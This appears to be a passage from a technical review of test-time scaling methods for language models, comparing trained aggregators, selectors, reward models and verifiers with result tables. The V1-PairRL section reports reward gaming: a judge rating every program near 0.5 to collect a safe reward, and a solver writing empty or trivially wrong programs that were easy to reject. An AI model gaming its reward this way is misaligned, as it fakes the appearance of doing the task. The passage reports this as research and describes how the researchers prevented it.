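The model's training on mathematics transferred poorly to other subjects. Qi and colleagues tested it on ARC-Challenge (school science), MMLU-Pro and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). They also tested a version that, before reinforcement learning, was trained to imitate explanations by GPT-4.1 Nano, which had been given the correct answers. The table shows results for the 3-billion-parameter models.

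| Method | ARC-Challenge | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt by the larger model | 88.7% | 43.6% | 62.4% |
| Majority voting | 91.4% | 49.2% | 66.2% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 89.0% | 39.8% | 64.6% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 91.8% | 50.4% | 63.9% |

On MMLU-Pro, the model trained only by reinforcement learning scored lower than a single attempt. Training it first by imitation fixed this but lowered mathematics scores by one or two points. It did not help on TruthfulQA, where no version consistently beat voting. Qi and colleagues suggest that truthfulness may need something other than reasoning over a set of answers. A simpler explanation is that the aggregator may share misconceptions with the model that wrote the candidates, and practice at comparing solutions to mathematics problems won't remove them.

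### Training a model only to select

In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, Toshniwal and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to return the number of a correct candidate. They used problems that the model solved less than half the time. Each set had two to 16 candidates, of which at least one and at most half were correct. The model could therefore always earn the reward, whereas some of AggLM's hard sets had no correct candidate. The model could still succeed by choosing the most common answer, because three correct solutions out of eight can win a vote when the wrong answers differ from one another.

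| Choosing among eight candidates from Qwen3-1.7B | Three mathematics competitions | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 36.1% | 33.5% |
| Majority voting | 47.0% | – |
| Prompted 1.7B selector | 37.9% | 34.7% |
| 1.7B selector trained on mathematics | 51.8% | 36.5% |
| 1.7B selector trained on code | 42.6% | 36.8% |
| Prompted 8B selector | 53.3% | 41.2% |
| Pass@8 | 61.1% | 45.6% |

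On mathematics, training brought the small selector close to a prompted model nearly five times its size. The selector recovered 63% of the headroom, about the same as AggLM on a similar set of competitions, although AggLM could also write new solutions. The selector's lead over voting came almost entirely from HMMT 2025, where it scored 36.3% and voting scored 25.0%. On the two AIME exams, the lead was less than two points.

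On code, the trained selector recovered only about 28% of the headroom. Toshniwal and colleagues attribute this to unit tests that sometimes pass a faulty program or fail a sound one, which makes the reward less reliable, and to the need to consider edge cases and running time as well as the main idea when judging code. But poor training data can't be the whole explanation, because the selector trained on mathematics did almost as well on code as the one trained on code.

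### Preparing a model for repeated aggregation

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model only the problem and rewards correct solutions, which can make the model worse at aggregation. After Venkatraman and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 this way, recursive self-aggregation (RSA) with the trained model did worse than RSA with the original model on four of five tasks.

They attribute the decline to training the model on problems alone and then giving it prompts full of candidate solutions. Their remedy, aggregation-aware training, mixes prompts that contain only the problem with prompts that also contain four candidates written by the original model, in RSA's format. In both cases, the model is rewarded for a correct final answer. The training data were 16,000 mathematics problems and about 12,000 puzzles.

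RSA always did better with this training than with ordinary reinforcement learning. It also did clearly better than with the original model on four of the five tasks, all except AIME 2025. One of the four was code, and the training data included no programming problems, so at least part of the skill carried over to a new subject.

The training candidates still come from the original model, so they don't match what the model produces once training has changed it. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes a version that always gives the aggregator candidates from the current model.

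Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2026), in *SPIRAL*, go further and train the model to write candidates that are useful to aggregate. Only the aggregated answer earns a reward. Each candidate then gets credit according to how well the sets containing it did compared with the average set. Suppose the model aggregates three pairs of candidates several times each, with these results:

| Pair | Correct aggregated answers | Compared with the average |
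|---|---|---|
| A and B | 75% | +25 points |
| A and C | 50% | 0 |
| B and D | 25% | −25 points |

A's credit is the average of +25 and 0, or +12.5. B and C get 0, and D gets −25. Training therefore makes solutions like A more likely, even if A's own answer was wrong, because A helped the aggregator succeed.

Hamid and colleagues compared this method with ordinary reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, giving each the same number of training tokens per problem. With RSA, the model trained with SPIRAL scored up to 13.5% higher. With majority voting, the two models did about equally well, so the benefit depended on aggregation by a model. The comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from better aggregation, because SPIRAL also raised pass@k. Having each model aggregate the other's candidates would help separate the two effects.

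### Learning to solve and judge together

V1-PairRL, the training part of *V1*, trains one model both to write programs and to compare them in pairs. For each problem, Singh and colleagues had Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 write four programs and make four pairwise judgements of them. Hidden tests showed which programs were correct. As the model's programs changed during training, so did the pairs it compared.

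The judge rates both programs from 1 to 10, and the method rescales each rating to a number v between 0 and 1. Let y be 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one. The judge's reward is the average over the two programs of

1 − |v − y| if |v − y| ≤ 0.2, and 0 otherwise

The 0.2 threshold means that a correct program must get at least 0.8, or a wrong one at most 0.2, to earn anything.

| Rating of the correct program | Rating of the wrong program | Reward | Reward without the threshold |
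|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.10 |

Singh and colleagues introduced the threshold because, without it, the model learned to rate every program near 0.5, which guaranteed a moderate reward without distinguishing better programs from worse ones. With the threshold, a middle rating earns nothing, but a confident guess still earns a reward half the time. The model may therefore learn to give extreme ratings even when it is unsure. This could be a drawback for V1-Infer, which treats a large gap between two ratings as a sign of confidence.

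The second way of gaming the reward involved both of the model's roles, writing programs and judging them. If the judge was trained on pairs in which both programs were wrong, the model could start writing empty or trivially wrong programs because they were easy to reject. The researchers prevented this by training the judge only on pairs with at least one correct program.

When each model chose among 16 programs, V1-PairRL beat a model that had learned to rate programs one at a time by 6.5 to 7.3 points on three coding benchmarks. Some of that lead probably comes from comparing programs at test time, which also helped models that weren't trained to do so. A second comparison removed this difference by using V1-Infer with both V1-PairRL and a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. V1-PairRL still led by 3.6 points on one version of LiveCodeBench. But its single attempts were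 also 2.7 to 2.9 points better on that benchmark, so most of the advantage may have come from better programs rather than better judging.

Learning to judge programs apparently also helped V1-PairRL write them. It did better on single attempts than the model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, by 8.7 points on CodeContests, although it wrote only four programs per problem during training and the other model wrote eight. Training on current programs also mattered, since a version whose judge learned from programs written before training began did worse on every benchmark.

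### Training on the candidates themselves

All of these aggregators read the candidates in a prompt. TTT-Consolidate, a method by Wu and colleagues, briefly trains the model on them instead. For each problem, it adjusts a small set of extra weights attached to a fixed model so that the model predicts the text of eight reasoning traces. The adjusted model then answers from the problem statement alone.

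Training on wrong solutions would normally just teach a model to repeat them. Wu and colleagues therefore first used other problems to train the starting values of the extra weights, so that a short round of training on mixed or wrong traces would lead to a good solution. They used solutions by GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Deep Think as examples. With eight wrong traces per problem, Qwen3-1.7B scored 26.7% on AIME 2026 with this preparation and 5.0% without it.

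The table gives averages over ten mathematics and science benchmarks for Qwen3-1.7B.

| Method | All eight traces wrong | At most three correct |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 0% | 22.7% |
| Prompted aggregator with thinking | 13.0% | 25.8% |
| Aggregator trained by reinforcement learning | 3.8% | 22.0% |
| TTT-Consolidate | 23.6% | 35.4% |

Solving the problems from scratch with up to 16,000 tokens of thinking scored 28.5%. So even this aggregation method did worse than solving from scratch at length when every trace was wrong, but better when some traces could be correct.

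The traces themselves helped. On a smaller set of tests, the prepared model scored 7.5% with no traces, 4.0% after training on traces from other problems, and 22.0% after training on traces from the same problem. Training on each trace separately and taking a vote gave 11.7%. This is better evidence of recombination than the printed examples from AggLM and RSA, because it includes the same model's score without the traces. But the traces came from several models of varying strength, so Qwen3-1.7B may not have been able to write some of the useful steps itself.

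In the same tests, the aggregator trained by reinforcement learning did worse than the prompted one, which seems to contradict the results for AggLM. Wu and colleagues used different training data and candidates from other models, and they excluded test cases where at least half of the candidates were correct. AggLM's averages include many such cases, so its advantage may not extend to problems where most candidates are wrong.

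Wu and colleagues also tested how much the aggregators relied on the traces' stated answers. They took sets in which four to seven of the eight traces were correct and swapped the final answers between correct and incorrect traces, so that most traces ended in a wrong answer but the reasoning was unchanged. Accuracy fell by up to 64 points for the aggregator trained by reinforcement learning and by up to 52 for the prompted one, but by only 5 to 17 for TTT-Consolidate. The two aggregators that read the traces in a prompt evidently depended heavily on the stated answers, and reinforcement learning had not removed that dependence. TTT-Consolidate has a built-in advantage in this test because the final answer is only a tiny part of the text it trains on.

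### Does a trained aggregator still check its own work?

All of these models were trained with an answer key, though none needs one after training. Venkatraman and colleagues class a model fine-tuned to verify as an external verifier. Yet they class RSA as implicit verification and present their own trained aggregator as a better way to run it. The two kinds of training differ little, since both reward a model for reaching the right conclusion about problems with known answers.

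If any use of an answer key counted as external help, very little would count as self-verification, because developers also train ordinary reasoning models on problems with known answers. The "untrained" aggregators in these comparisons have had that training too, but they haven't been trained to aggregate.

A more useful distinction seems to be whether the same model writes and judges the candidates. The Sample Set Aggregator is an external verifier by that standard, because it is a separate model that never solves the problems. V1-PairRL and the version of AggLM that does both jobs still judge their own work. They remain exposed to shared errors because training teaches them to compare solutions but doesn't give them a second source of knowledge.

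Such training needs an answer key to supply the reward, so it can't be done on questions that nobody can check automatically, where aggregation would be most valuable. To help on those questions, training on checkable problems has to transfer. Training on mathematics and puzzles improved aggregation on code in Venkatraman and colleagues' experiments, but training on mathematics alone left the Sample Set Aggregator worse than a single attempt on MMLU-Pro.

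## How does self-verification compare with reward models and external verifiers?

A model needs only a prompt to judge its own candidate solutions. An external verifier needs something more, such as labelled solutions, a second model, or a problem stated so precisely that a program can check the answer, but it may catch errors that the solver would miss.

### What each kind of verifier needs

| Verifier | What it does | What it needs that self-verification doesn't |
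|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward model | Gives a whole solution one score | Many solutions labelled right or wrong |
| Process reward model | Scores each step of a solution | Labels for individual steps |
| Generative verifier | Writes out a check, then answers yes or no | A second model, or example checks to train on |
| Exact checker | Tests an answer against formal rules | A formal statement of the problem |

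An outcome reward model is usually a language model that developers have retrained to return a number instead of text. Its training labels are easy to produce because a program can compare each solution's final answer with the answer key, but this method also marks a solution as correct when it reaches the right answer by bad reasoning.

A process reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct, assuming the earlier steps are. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) multiplies these probabilities to score a whole solution, which penalises longer solutions. If every step scores 0.95, a solution with five steps gets 0.77 and one with twenty gets 0.36. This penalty may happen to help, because *Give Up to Get More* (2026) reports that correct solutions were shorter than incorrect ones on every set of problems it tested.

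Labeling steps takes a lot of human work or computation, because either people write the labels or developers run many continuations from each step and count how many reach the right answer. A step can also be correct but useless, such as one that restates the problem. Fadeeva and colleagues therefore trained a second model to predict whether a partial solution would end in the right answer, and used both models' scores to choose steps while the solver was still writing. On average, this was more accurate than voting or scoring finished solutions. They chose steps partly at random, because a search that always follows the highest score can follow the reward model's mistakes.

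A generative verifier reasons in words before it gives a verdict. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, take the probability of "yes" as the score and average it over several checks of the same solution. When the solver is prompted to check its own solutions this way, it is doing pointwise self-verification. They also trained a better verifier by having GPT-4o write example checks with access to the reference solution, keeping only those with the right verdict, and training the smaller model to imitate them.

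### Reward models against voting and aggregation

In their study of the trained aggregator AggLM, Zhao and colleagues also used two 2024 AceMath reward models to score the same sets of eight candidates. The table shows averages over the four competitions.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B, thinking | Qwen3-8B, thinking | Qwen3-1.7B, not thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 33.0% | 57.8% | 7.9% |
| Majority voting | 42.4% | 65.3% | 12.4% |
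| Top score from AceMath-7B | 37.6% | 57.8% | 14.5% |
| Top score from AceMath-72B | 37.1% | 58.6% | 16.0% |
| Prompted Qwen3-1.7B | 41.5% | 65.7% | 18.7% |
| Pass@8 | 54.7% | 74.1% | 21.9% |

With thinking-mode candidates, the reward models did worse than voting in 15 of 16 comparisons. On solutions by Qwen3-8B, choosing the one that AceMath-7B scored highest was no better than picking at random. Using the scores to weight the votes did even worse, at 54.9% with the 7B model and 56.0% with the 72B one. This is odd because weighted voting would normally score close to the other two methods. The cause may be how the scores were converted into weights. For example, if some scores were negative, extra votes for an answer could count against it.

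The reward models were more useful when the solver answered without thinking first. In that setting, AceMath-7B beat voting on three of the four competitions, and AceMath-72B beat it on all four. Zhao and colleagues suggest that learned scores help more when the candidates are weak or noisy. Ji and colleagues found a similar pattern using a language model as judge, which improved results far more when the solver had answered without reasoning.

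Used as an aggregator with only a prompt, Qwen3-1.7B had a higher average than both reward models in every column, although AceMath-72B is about 42 times its size. This is the best result for self-verification in these tables, but the aggregator did more than select among candidates. On HMMT 2024, with non-thinking candidates, it scored 16.3%, slightly above the pass@8 of 16.1%, so it must have written some correct answers that no candidate contained, which a reward model can't do.

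Qi and colleagues compared their Sample Set Aggregator with three reward models, using five candidate solutions per problem. They averaged the scores over five sets of mathematics problems.

| Method | Training examples | Qwen2.5 candidates | Llama 3.1 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | – | 49.7% | 39.5% |
| Prompted Qwen2.5-7B | – | 43.8% | 39.8% |
| Llama outcome reward model (8B) | 273,000 | 50.0% | 40.6% |
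| Shepherd process reward model (7B) | 440,000 | 46.1% | – |
| Qwen process reward model (7B) | over 3 million | 53.0% | 43.4% |
| Sample Set Aggregator (3B) | 140,000 | 56.1% | 42.0% |

On Qwen candidates, the aggregator's lead over the Qwen reward model came almost entirely from MATH (7.4 points) and the olympiad problems (7.7 points). Part of the olympiad lead probably comes from formatting, because the aggregator sometimes restated a correct answer that the grading software had failed to extract from a candidate. A reward model that picked the same candidate would get no credit.

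On Llama candidates, the reward model scored 1.4 points higher than the aggregator, which had trained only on Qwen candidates. One more correct answer on AIME and one more on AMC account for 1.2 of those points, so the two methods were about equal.

### Were the reward models out of date?

The AceMath models are older than Qwen3, so they can't have been trained on solutions like the ones they scored. AggLM was trained on solutions by Qwen3-1.7B. The prompted Qwen3-1.7B had no such training, but the solutions were written in its own style. AceMath's low scores are therefore weak evidence about how well a reward model trained on a current model's solutions could do.

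The Qwen process reward model is harder to dismiss as outdated, because Fadeeva and colleagues still used what appears to be the same model as their main verifier in November 2026. It was also trained on about 20 times as much data as the Sample Set Aggregator and, unlike the Aggregator, started from a model that already specialised in mathematics.

Neither approach is clearly more efficient. A 72-billion-parameter reward model needs about 42 times as much computation per token as a 1.7-billion-parameter aggregator like AggLM, but the reward model only has to read the candidates, while the aggregator also writes thousands of tokens, one after another.

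These reward models also judge each candidate alone, which put language model judges at a disadvantage in the earlier experiments. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) describes trained verifiers that read several candidates together, which makes them a fairer comparison for an aggregator.

### A judge from another model family

A second language model is the easiest external verifier to obtain. In Lu and colleagues' study of 37 models, verification helped most when the solver and verifier came from different families, less when they were different models from the same family, and least when a model judged its own solutions. Gains were also smaller when the two models' solutions were more alike.

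Some of this pattern arises because strong models judging other families' work are often judging weaker solvers, which leave more errors to remove. The verdicts also changed with the family being judged. Better solvers tended to approve their own mistakes and those of other models in their family, but they accepted slightly fewer wrong solutions from other families.

*Hard2Verify* gives more mixed evidence on whether models favour their own solutions when checking individual steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions and 85.1% of those in GPT-5's, which looks like a preference for its own style. It was also worst at rejecting wrong steps in its own solutions. But GPT-5 was also worst at rejecting Gemini's wrong steps, which favouritism can't explain, so Gemini's mistakes may be harder to spot.

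Jain tested external verifiers on the 86 AIME problems where GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.5-flash had chosen poorly among their own answers. A stronger verifier from another family raised accuracy by 3.5 points over self-selection, and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3. Jain concludes that an external verifier is useful only if it is at least as capable as the solver. That is plausible, but the gain amounts to only three problems and the loss to two. Testing a verifier of equal strength from another family would show whether the different family helps by itself.

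### Checking or voting for the same price

Singhi and colleagues compared generative verifiers with voting at equal computing cost. If a solver writes S solutions and checks each one V times, and a check is λ times as long as a solution, the cost in units of one solution is

C = S(1 + λV)

The trained verifier checked each solution 32 times, and each check was twice as long as the solution (λ = 2), so generating and checking a solution took 65 times as much compute as generating it alone. Eight checked solutions therefore took as much compute as a vote over 520 unchecked ones. The verifier looked four times as efficient as voting when the two were compared by number of solutions, but it was much less efficient when they were compared by total compute.

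| Solver and problems | Verifier | Compute needed to match voting's best | Gain over voting, and compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | trained | 8 times | 3.8%, 128 times |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH | trained | 64 times | 5.4%, 512 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | trained | 16 times | nearly double, 256 times |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | prompted | 4 times | 1.7%, 64 times |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | prompted | 4 times | 2.5%, 16 times |

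The last two rows show pure self-verification, in which the solver is prompted to check its own work. In a direct comparison, a trained verifier matched the accuracy of a prompted one with as little as one-sixteenth of the computation.

Checking becomes worthwhile once voting stops improving, at around 128 samples for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH. It helped most on the hardest of these problems, where accuracy was up to 30% higher than with voting in relative terms. Singhi and colleagues found that when a lot of computation is available, the number of solutions should grow faster than the number of checks per solution. Based on their fitted curves, ten times the computation is best used to generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and check each one about 2.5 times as often.

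These results apply to judging candidates one at a time. A method like GenSelect, which puts up to 16 candidates in one prompt, needs far fewer calls, so its compute use could compare much better with that of voting.

*When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that could decline to answer. Qwen3-14B answered 100 GPQA science questions in each of three runs. GPT-OSS-20B rewrote each solution as a chain of small steps, each with a stated justification, and Qwen3-14B then judged the steps. The system gave an answer only when every step passed.

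The step-checking method answered 35% of the time and was right in 87.6% of those cases, while the solver's first answers to all the questions were right 56.3% of the time. With about the same number of output tokens, the solver could write eight solutions to each question. On the 35 questions where those eight solutions agreed most, accuracy was 82.9%. The 4.8-point difference has a 95% interval from −8.2 to 18.5, so the step checks have no clear advantage over measuring agreement.

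Using a judge from a different model family did not help. When Qwen3-14B filled every role, 75.4% of the answers that passed were right, and the system answered 30.5% of attempts. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the figures were 74.1% and 19.3%. The comparison is rough because the two versions accepted different questions.

Gupta and colleagues also asked outside language models to audit the 105 accepted solutions. The auditors approved 61.0% to 67.6% of them, depending on how their verdicts were combined, although 87.6% had correct answers. The main auditor rejected the reasoning in 25 solutions with correct answers. Some of these rejections may be mistakes, since no person or proof checker settled the disagreements.

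### Why more samples can't fix a bad verifier

Suppose a solver is right with probability p on each attempt. The verifier accepts a correct solution with probability TPR (the true positive rate) and a wrong one with probability FPR (the false positive rate). On any attempt, the chance of accepting a correct solution is p·TPR, and the chance of accepting a wrong one is (1 − p)·FPR. If the solver keeps trying until the verifier accepts something, the final answer is correct with probability

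p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

If 20% of attempts are correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions and 10% of incorrect ones, then an accepted solution has a 69% chance of being correct (0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08)). More attempts raise the chance that the verifier accepts something, but not the chance that an accepted solution is correct.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the exact accuracy for a fixed number of attempts, N. If the verifier accepts each attempt with probability s (0.26 here) and the system returns a random accepted solution, accuracy is the limit above multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)^N.

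| Attempts | Accuracy with this verifier | Accuracy with a perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.0% | 20.0% |
| 4 | 48.5% | 59.0% |
| 8 | 63.0% | 83.2% |
| 16 | 68.7% | 97.2% |
| 32 | 69.2% | 99.9% |

For a few attempts, the imperfect verifier does nearly as well as a perfect one. After 16, it has almost nothing left to gain.

Before checking, the odds that an attempt is correct are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25 to 1. Acceptance multiplies them by TPR/FPR, which is 9, giving 2.25 to 1, so the limit is a 69% chance of being correct. Raising TPR to 1 would lift the limit only to 71%, while halving FPR would lift it to 82%. To reach 95% with the same TPR, the verifier would have to accept no more than about 1.2% of wrong solutions.

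The formula applies to each problem separately, and figures pooled over a whole benchmark can be badly misleading. Suppose the same verifier checks solutions to two equally common kinds of problem, easy ones that the solver gets right 90% of the time and hard ones that it gets right 10% of the time. After one attempt at each problem, 90% of the accepted solutions are correct. But if the solver continues until it has an accepted solution for every problem, accuracy is 98.8% on the easy problems and only 50% on the hard ones, or 74.4% overall. The solver finishes the easy problems early, so most of the later acceptances are on hard problems.

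Lu and colleagues tested how well verifier gain, their measure described earlier, predicts the actual benefit of repeated attempts. Across 144 combinations of solver and verifier, the prediction became more accurate as the limit on attempts rose from three to ten.

Asking the verifier again doesn't necessarily raise the limit either. Iyengar proves that a majority vote over several checks lowers it if the vote increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. Suppose each check accepts any correct solution with probability 0.95. It never accepts four-fifths of the wrong solutions, but accepts each of the rest with probability 0.6. A single check then has an FPR of 0.12, and with p = 0.2 the limit is 66%. With many checks, the majority vote accepts every correct solution, but also every wrong solution in the remaining fifth, so the FPR rises to 0.20 and the limit falls to 56%.

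In Iyengar's data, language model judges met this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA. For a third of the wrong MATH-500 answers, at least six of eight judges marked the answer correct, so additional judges would mostly make the same mistakes.

When a reward model picks the top-scored candidate, accuracy approaches a different limit as the pool grows, namely the share of correct solutions among those with the very highest scores. If a few wrong solutions get the very highest scores, a larger pool is more likely to contain one of them.

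### What an exact checker changes

An exact checker never accepts a wrong solution, so its FPR is zero. The accuracy limit is then 100% for any problem that the solver can sometimes solve and the checker can recognise as solved. If the checker rejects some correct solutions, the solver just needs more attempts. With p = 0.2, accuracy would still reach 81% after 16 attempts if the checker rejected half the correct solutions, well above the 69% limit in the earlier example.

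The clearest examples of exact checkers are programs that test a solution against a puzzle's rules, and proof checkers such as Lean, which confirm that each step of a formal proof follows logically. Gupta and colleagues point out that someone must still check that the formal statement matches the original problem. Otherwise, the proof may be valid but for the wrong problem.

*Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests puzzle solvers with and without a rule checker. The solvers are small neural networks, not language models, and they repeatedly refine a whole grid. Without the checker, they choose an answer using their own scores or the agreement between attempts.

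| Solver and puzzle | With a rule checker | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| New search method, Sudoku | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| New search method, Nurikabe | 95.9% | 88.4% |
| New search method, Tapa | 95.9% | 86.7% |
| Attractor, mazes | 80.7% | 53.6% |

The loss without a checker ranged from almost nothing to 27 points, so how well a solver's own scores work can vary from very well to poorly depending on the puzzle. The checker also affected when the search stopped, so the differences don't come only from the choice of final answer.

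Tests for computer programs are usually inexact checkers. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that unit tests can miss unusual inputs, while checkers for mathematics answers often accept only some of the valid forms. The second fault is much less harmful, because it doesn't lead to wrong answers being accepted and more sampling can make up for it.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the first fault by using the original tests of two programming benchmarks as the verifier and much larger test suites as the ground truth. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also rounded them down to whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

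On one of the benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B solved an easy group of tasks 87% of the time and a hard group 13% of the time. The original tests accepted about a quarter of wrong programs. With these figures, the formula gives an accuracy limit of 96% on the easy tasks and 37% on the hard ones. Several weak models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many samples they generated, because too many of the programs that passed were wrong.

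Stroebl and colleagues also considered the harm done by a faulty program. If that harm was four times the benefit of a correct program, the best policy for all four models they examined was to stop after at most five attempts, even if computation was free. The chance that an accepted program was wrong rose with each attempt, for the same reason as in the example with easy and hard problems.

Iyengar reports that false positive rates rise with the solver's ability, which is compatible with the finding that weak models have more false positives. Iyengar measures how many wrong programs pass the tests, while the other study measures how many passing programs are wrong. Suppose every correct program passes. A weak model is right 30% of the time and 10% of its wrong programs pass, while a strong model is right 80% of the time and 20% of its wrong programs pass. The strong model's mistakes are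 harder to catch, but only 5% of its passing programs are wrong, compared with 19% for the weak model.

### The theory of verifier-based scaling

Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, prove that verifier-based training methods make better use of long reasoning than verifier-free ones. In verifier-based training, the model writes its own solutions and learns from labels that mark which are correct, while in verifier-free training it learns to imitate an expert's correct solutions.

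The proof uses a reward that grows with the number of tokens left after the model first reaches the right answer, so it counts speed as well as accuracy. With H tokens allowed and n training examples, imitation falls short of the best achievable reward by at least about H/√n in the worst case, while a simple verifier-based method falls short by at most about H/n. If n grows in proportion to H, the shortfall for imitation is at least about √H, which doubles when H and n both quadruple, while the shortfall for the verifier-based method stays roughly constant.

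The result has two main conditions. The model's solutions to a problem must vary widely in reward, for example because some correct ones are much longer than others. The model must also have a reasonable chance of writing solutions somewhat better than its own average. Variety makes imitation harder, because the model has to copy many styles, but it gives a verifier-based method better solutions to reinforce. Setlur and colleagues found that common models met both conditions, and their experiments with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters were consistent with the theory.

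The theorem compares two kinds of training, so it does not show that self-verification is worse than external verification for choosing among finished candidates. It also does not cover majority voting or a prompted aggregator. AggLM counts as verifier-based under the theorem's definition because its training reward came from an answer key.

Setlur and colleagues also don't assume that checking is easier than solving. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* calls that assumption irrelevant to language models to the extent that they work by approximate retrieval. The advantage that Setlur and colleagues prove depends on labels that reflect whether solutions are correct. If the model supplied the labels itself, training would also reinforce every wrong solution it accepted.

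## Does aggregation work on long agent tasks and proofs?

Most of the experiments so far used problems with a short final answer and solutions that fit in one prompt. An AI agent is a system in which a language model repeatedly uses tools such as web search. Each candidate solution from an agent is a long record of searches, pages and reasoning, and it may end in a report instead of a single answer. A mathematical proof may also have no final answer, and two correct proofs of the same theorem can look nothing alike.

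Voting can't choose among reports or proofs, because they almost never match. Several agent records may also be too long to read together. The evidence that settles a question is often on a web page that the agent opened or one it never found, so an aggregator that reads only the final answers may be unable to tell which is right. Similarly, when V1-Infer chose among software patches on SWE-bench Lite, it read the changed code but was not given test results.

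### Searching through the attempts

BrowseComp is a set of hard factual questions that take many steps of web browsing to answer. In the tests in *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, eight attempts by GLM-4.7-Flash at one of these questions came to about 520,000 tokens on average, four times what the model was allowed to read at once. The paper's system, AggAgent, therefore leaves the records outside the prompt and gives the aggregator tools for searching them:

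1. The aggregator starts with the question and some basic facts about each attempt, such as its length and the number of tool calls.
2. It retrieves all the final answers and looks for disagreements.
3. It searches individual records for keywords, and reads a stretch of a record in full when a search isn't enough.
4. It writes a final answer, which doesn't have to match any of the existing ones.

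The same model makes the attempts and aggregates them. It can't run new web searches while aggregating, so it has only the evidence it collected during the attempts.

The table shows results for MiniMax-M2.5, an open model from February 2026, with eight attempts per question. BrowseComp-Plus replaces the live web with a fixed collection of documents, and DeepSearchQA questions require complete sets of answers.

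| Method | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-Plus | Humanity's Last Exam | DeepSearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 50.2% | 64.2% | 45.7% | 54.4% |
| Majority voting | 60.7% | 68.7% | 53.5% | – |
| Most confident attempt | 70.7% | 76.0% | 58.1% | 64.0% |
| Aggregator that reads only final answers | 70.7% | 76.7% | 54.2% | 62.0% |
| AggAgent | 71.3% | 77.3% | 60.0% | 65.3% |
| Pass@8 | 73.3% | 78.7% | 72.3% | 82.7% |

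AggAgent recovered about 91% of the headroom on both versions of BrowseComp, 54% on Humanity's Last Exam and 39% on DeepSearchQA. But choosing the attempt with the highest stated confidence did almost as well. AggAgent's lead was one to three questions out of about 150 on each benchmark. The lead was larger with the weaker GLM-4.7-Flash, ranging from four questions on BrowseComp-Plus to 21 on DeepSearchQA.

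Stated confidence was surprisingly useful, given that it helped little in the polling experiments on factual questions. An agent's confidence may be more reliable because it partly reflects whether the search found a page with the answer. It was a good guide to correctness on both versions of BrowseComp, but had almost no relation to the quality of long reports.

AggAgent seems to depend more on the retrieved evidence than on the agents' reasoning about it. Hiding the agents' private reasoning lowered the average score over six benchmarks by 2.8 points for GLM, 1.3 for Qwen3.5-122B and less than 0.1 for MiniMax. Searching step by step also helped. When a program instead retrieved relevant passages once and gave them to the aggregator, the average was 1.0 to 4.6 points lower than AggAgent's, depending on the model and search method.

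The other two benchmarks ask for long medical answers and research reports, which language models grade against lists of criteria. On the medical questions, GLM scored 8.7 with a single attempt, 15.7 with an aggregator that read only the final answers, and 28.0 with AggAgent. A version of AggAgent that had to return one of the existing attempts was competitive on search questions but did much worse than the normal version on these two benchmarks. Each report may contain good points that the others lack, and returning only one report loses the points in the others.

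AggAgent added 5.7% to the cost of the eight attempts, while summarising every record before aggregation added 41%. The paper also reports a score above pass@8, which pure selection can't achieve, but this was with MiniMax aggregating GLM's attempts on BrowseComp-Plus, and the margin was one question out of 150.

### Correct attempts that AggAgent missed

The researchers also examined cases in which at least one of MiniMax's eight attempts was correct but AggAgent's answer was wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, AggAgent found the decisive evidence but misread or ignored it in 13 of 19 cases (68%). It failed to find the evidence in two other cases, accepted a plausible but wrong attempt in two, and failed to combine partial findings in the last two.

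Misread evidence was also the main cause of failure on DeepSearchQA, at 58% of cases. The paper reports 45 cases, but this is probably an error for 26, since most of the percentages fit 26 cases and pass@8 exceeds AggAgent's score by 26 questions. The 58% would then be 15 cases. The two versions of BrowseComp had only five missed cases between them, too few to draw much from. On the other two benchmarks, better search tools would not have fixed most of the failures, because the aggregator usually had the right passage already.

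These counts also suggest that synthesis rarely produced a correct answer when all eight of MiniMax's attempts were wrong. On BrowseComp, BrowseComp-Plus and Humanity's Last Exam, the number of missed cases equals the gap between pass@8 and AggAgent's score, so AggAgent never did this on those benchmarks unless the researchers left some cases out.

### Selecting by shared evidence

If synthesis rarely adds new correct answers on search questions, a selector that needs less compute might do just as well. *TRACE* (Zhou, Xiong and Tan, 2026) trains a small neural network to choose one of the existing attempts. It turns each set of attempts into a graph, with a point for every search and every piece of evidence. The graph connects two attempts when they open the same document, even if they read different passages.

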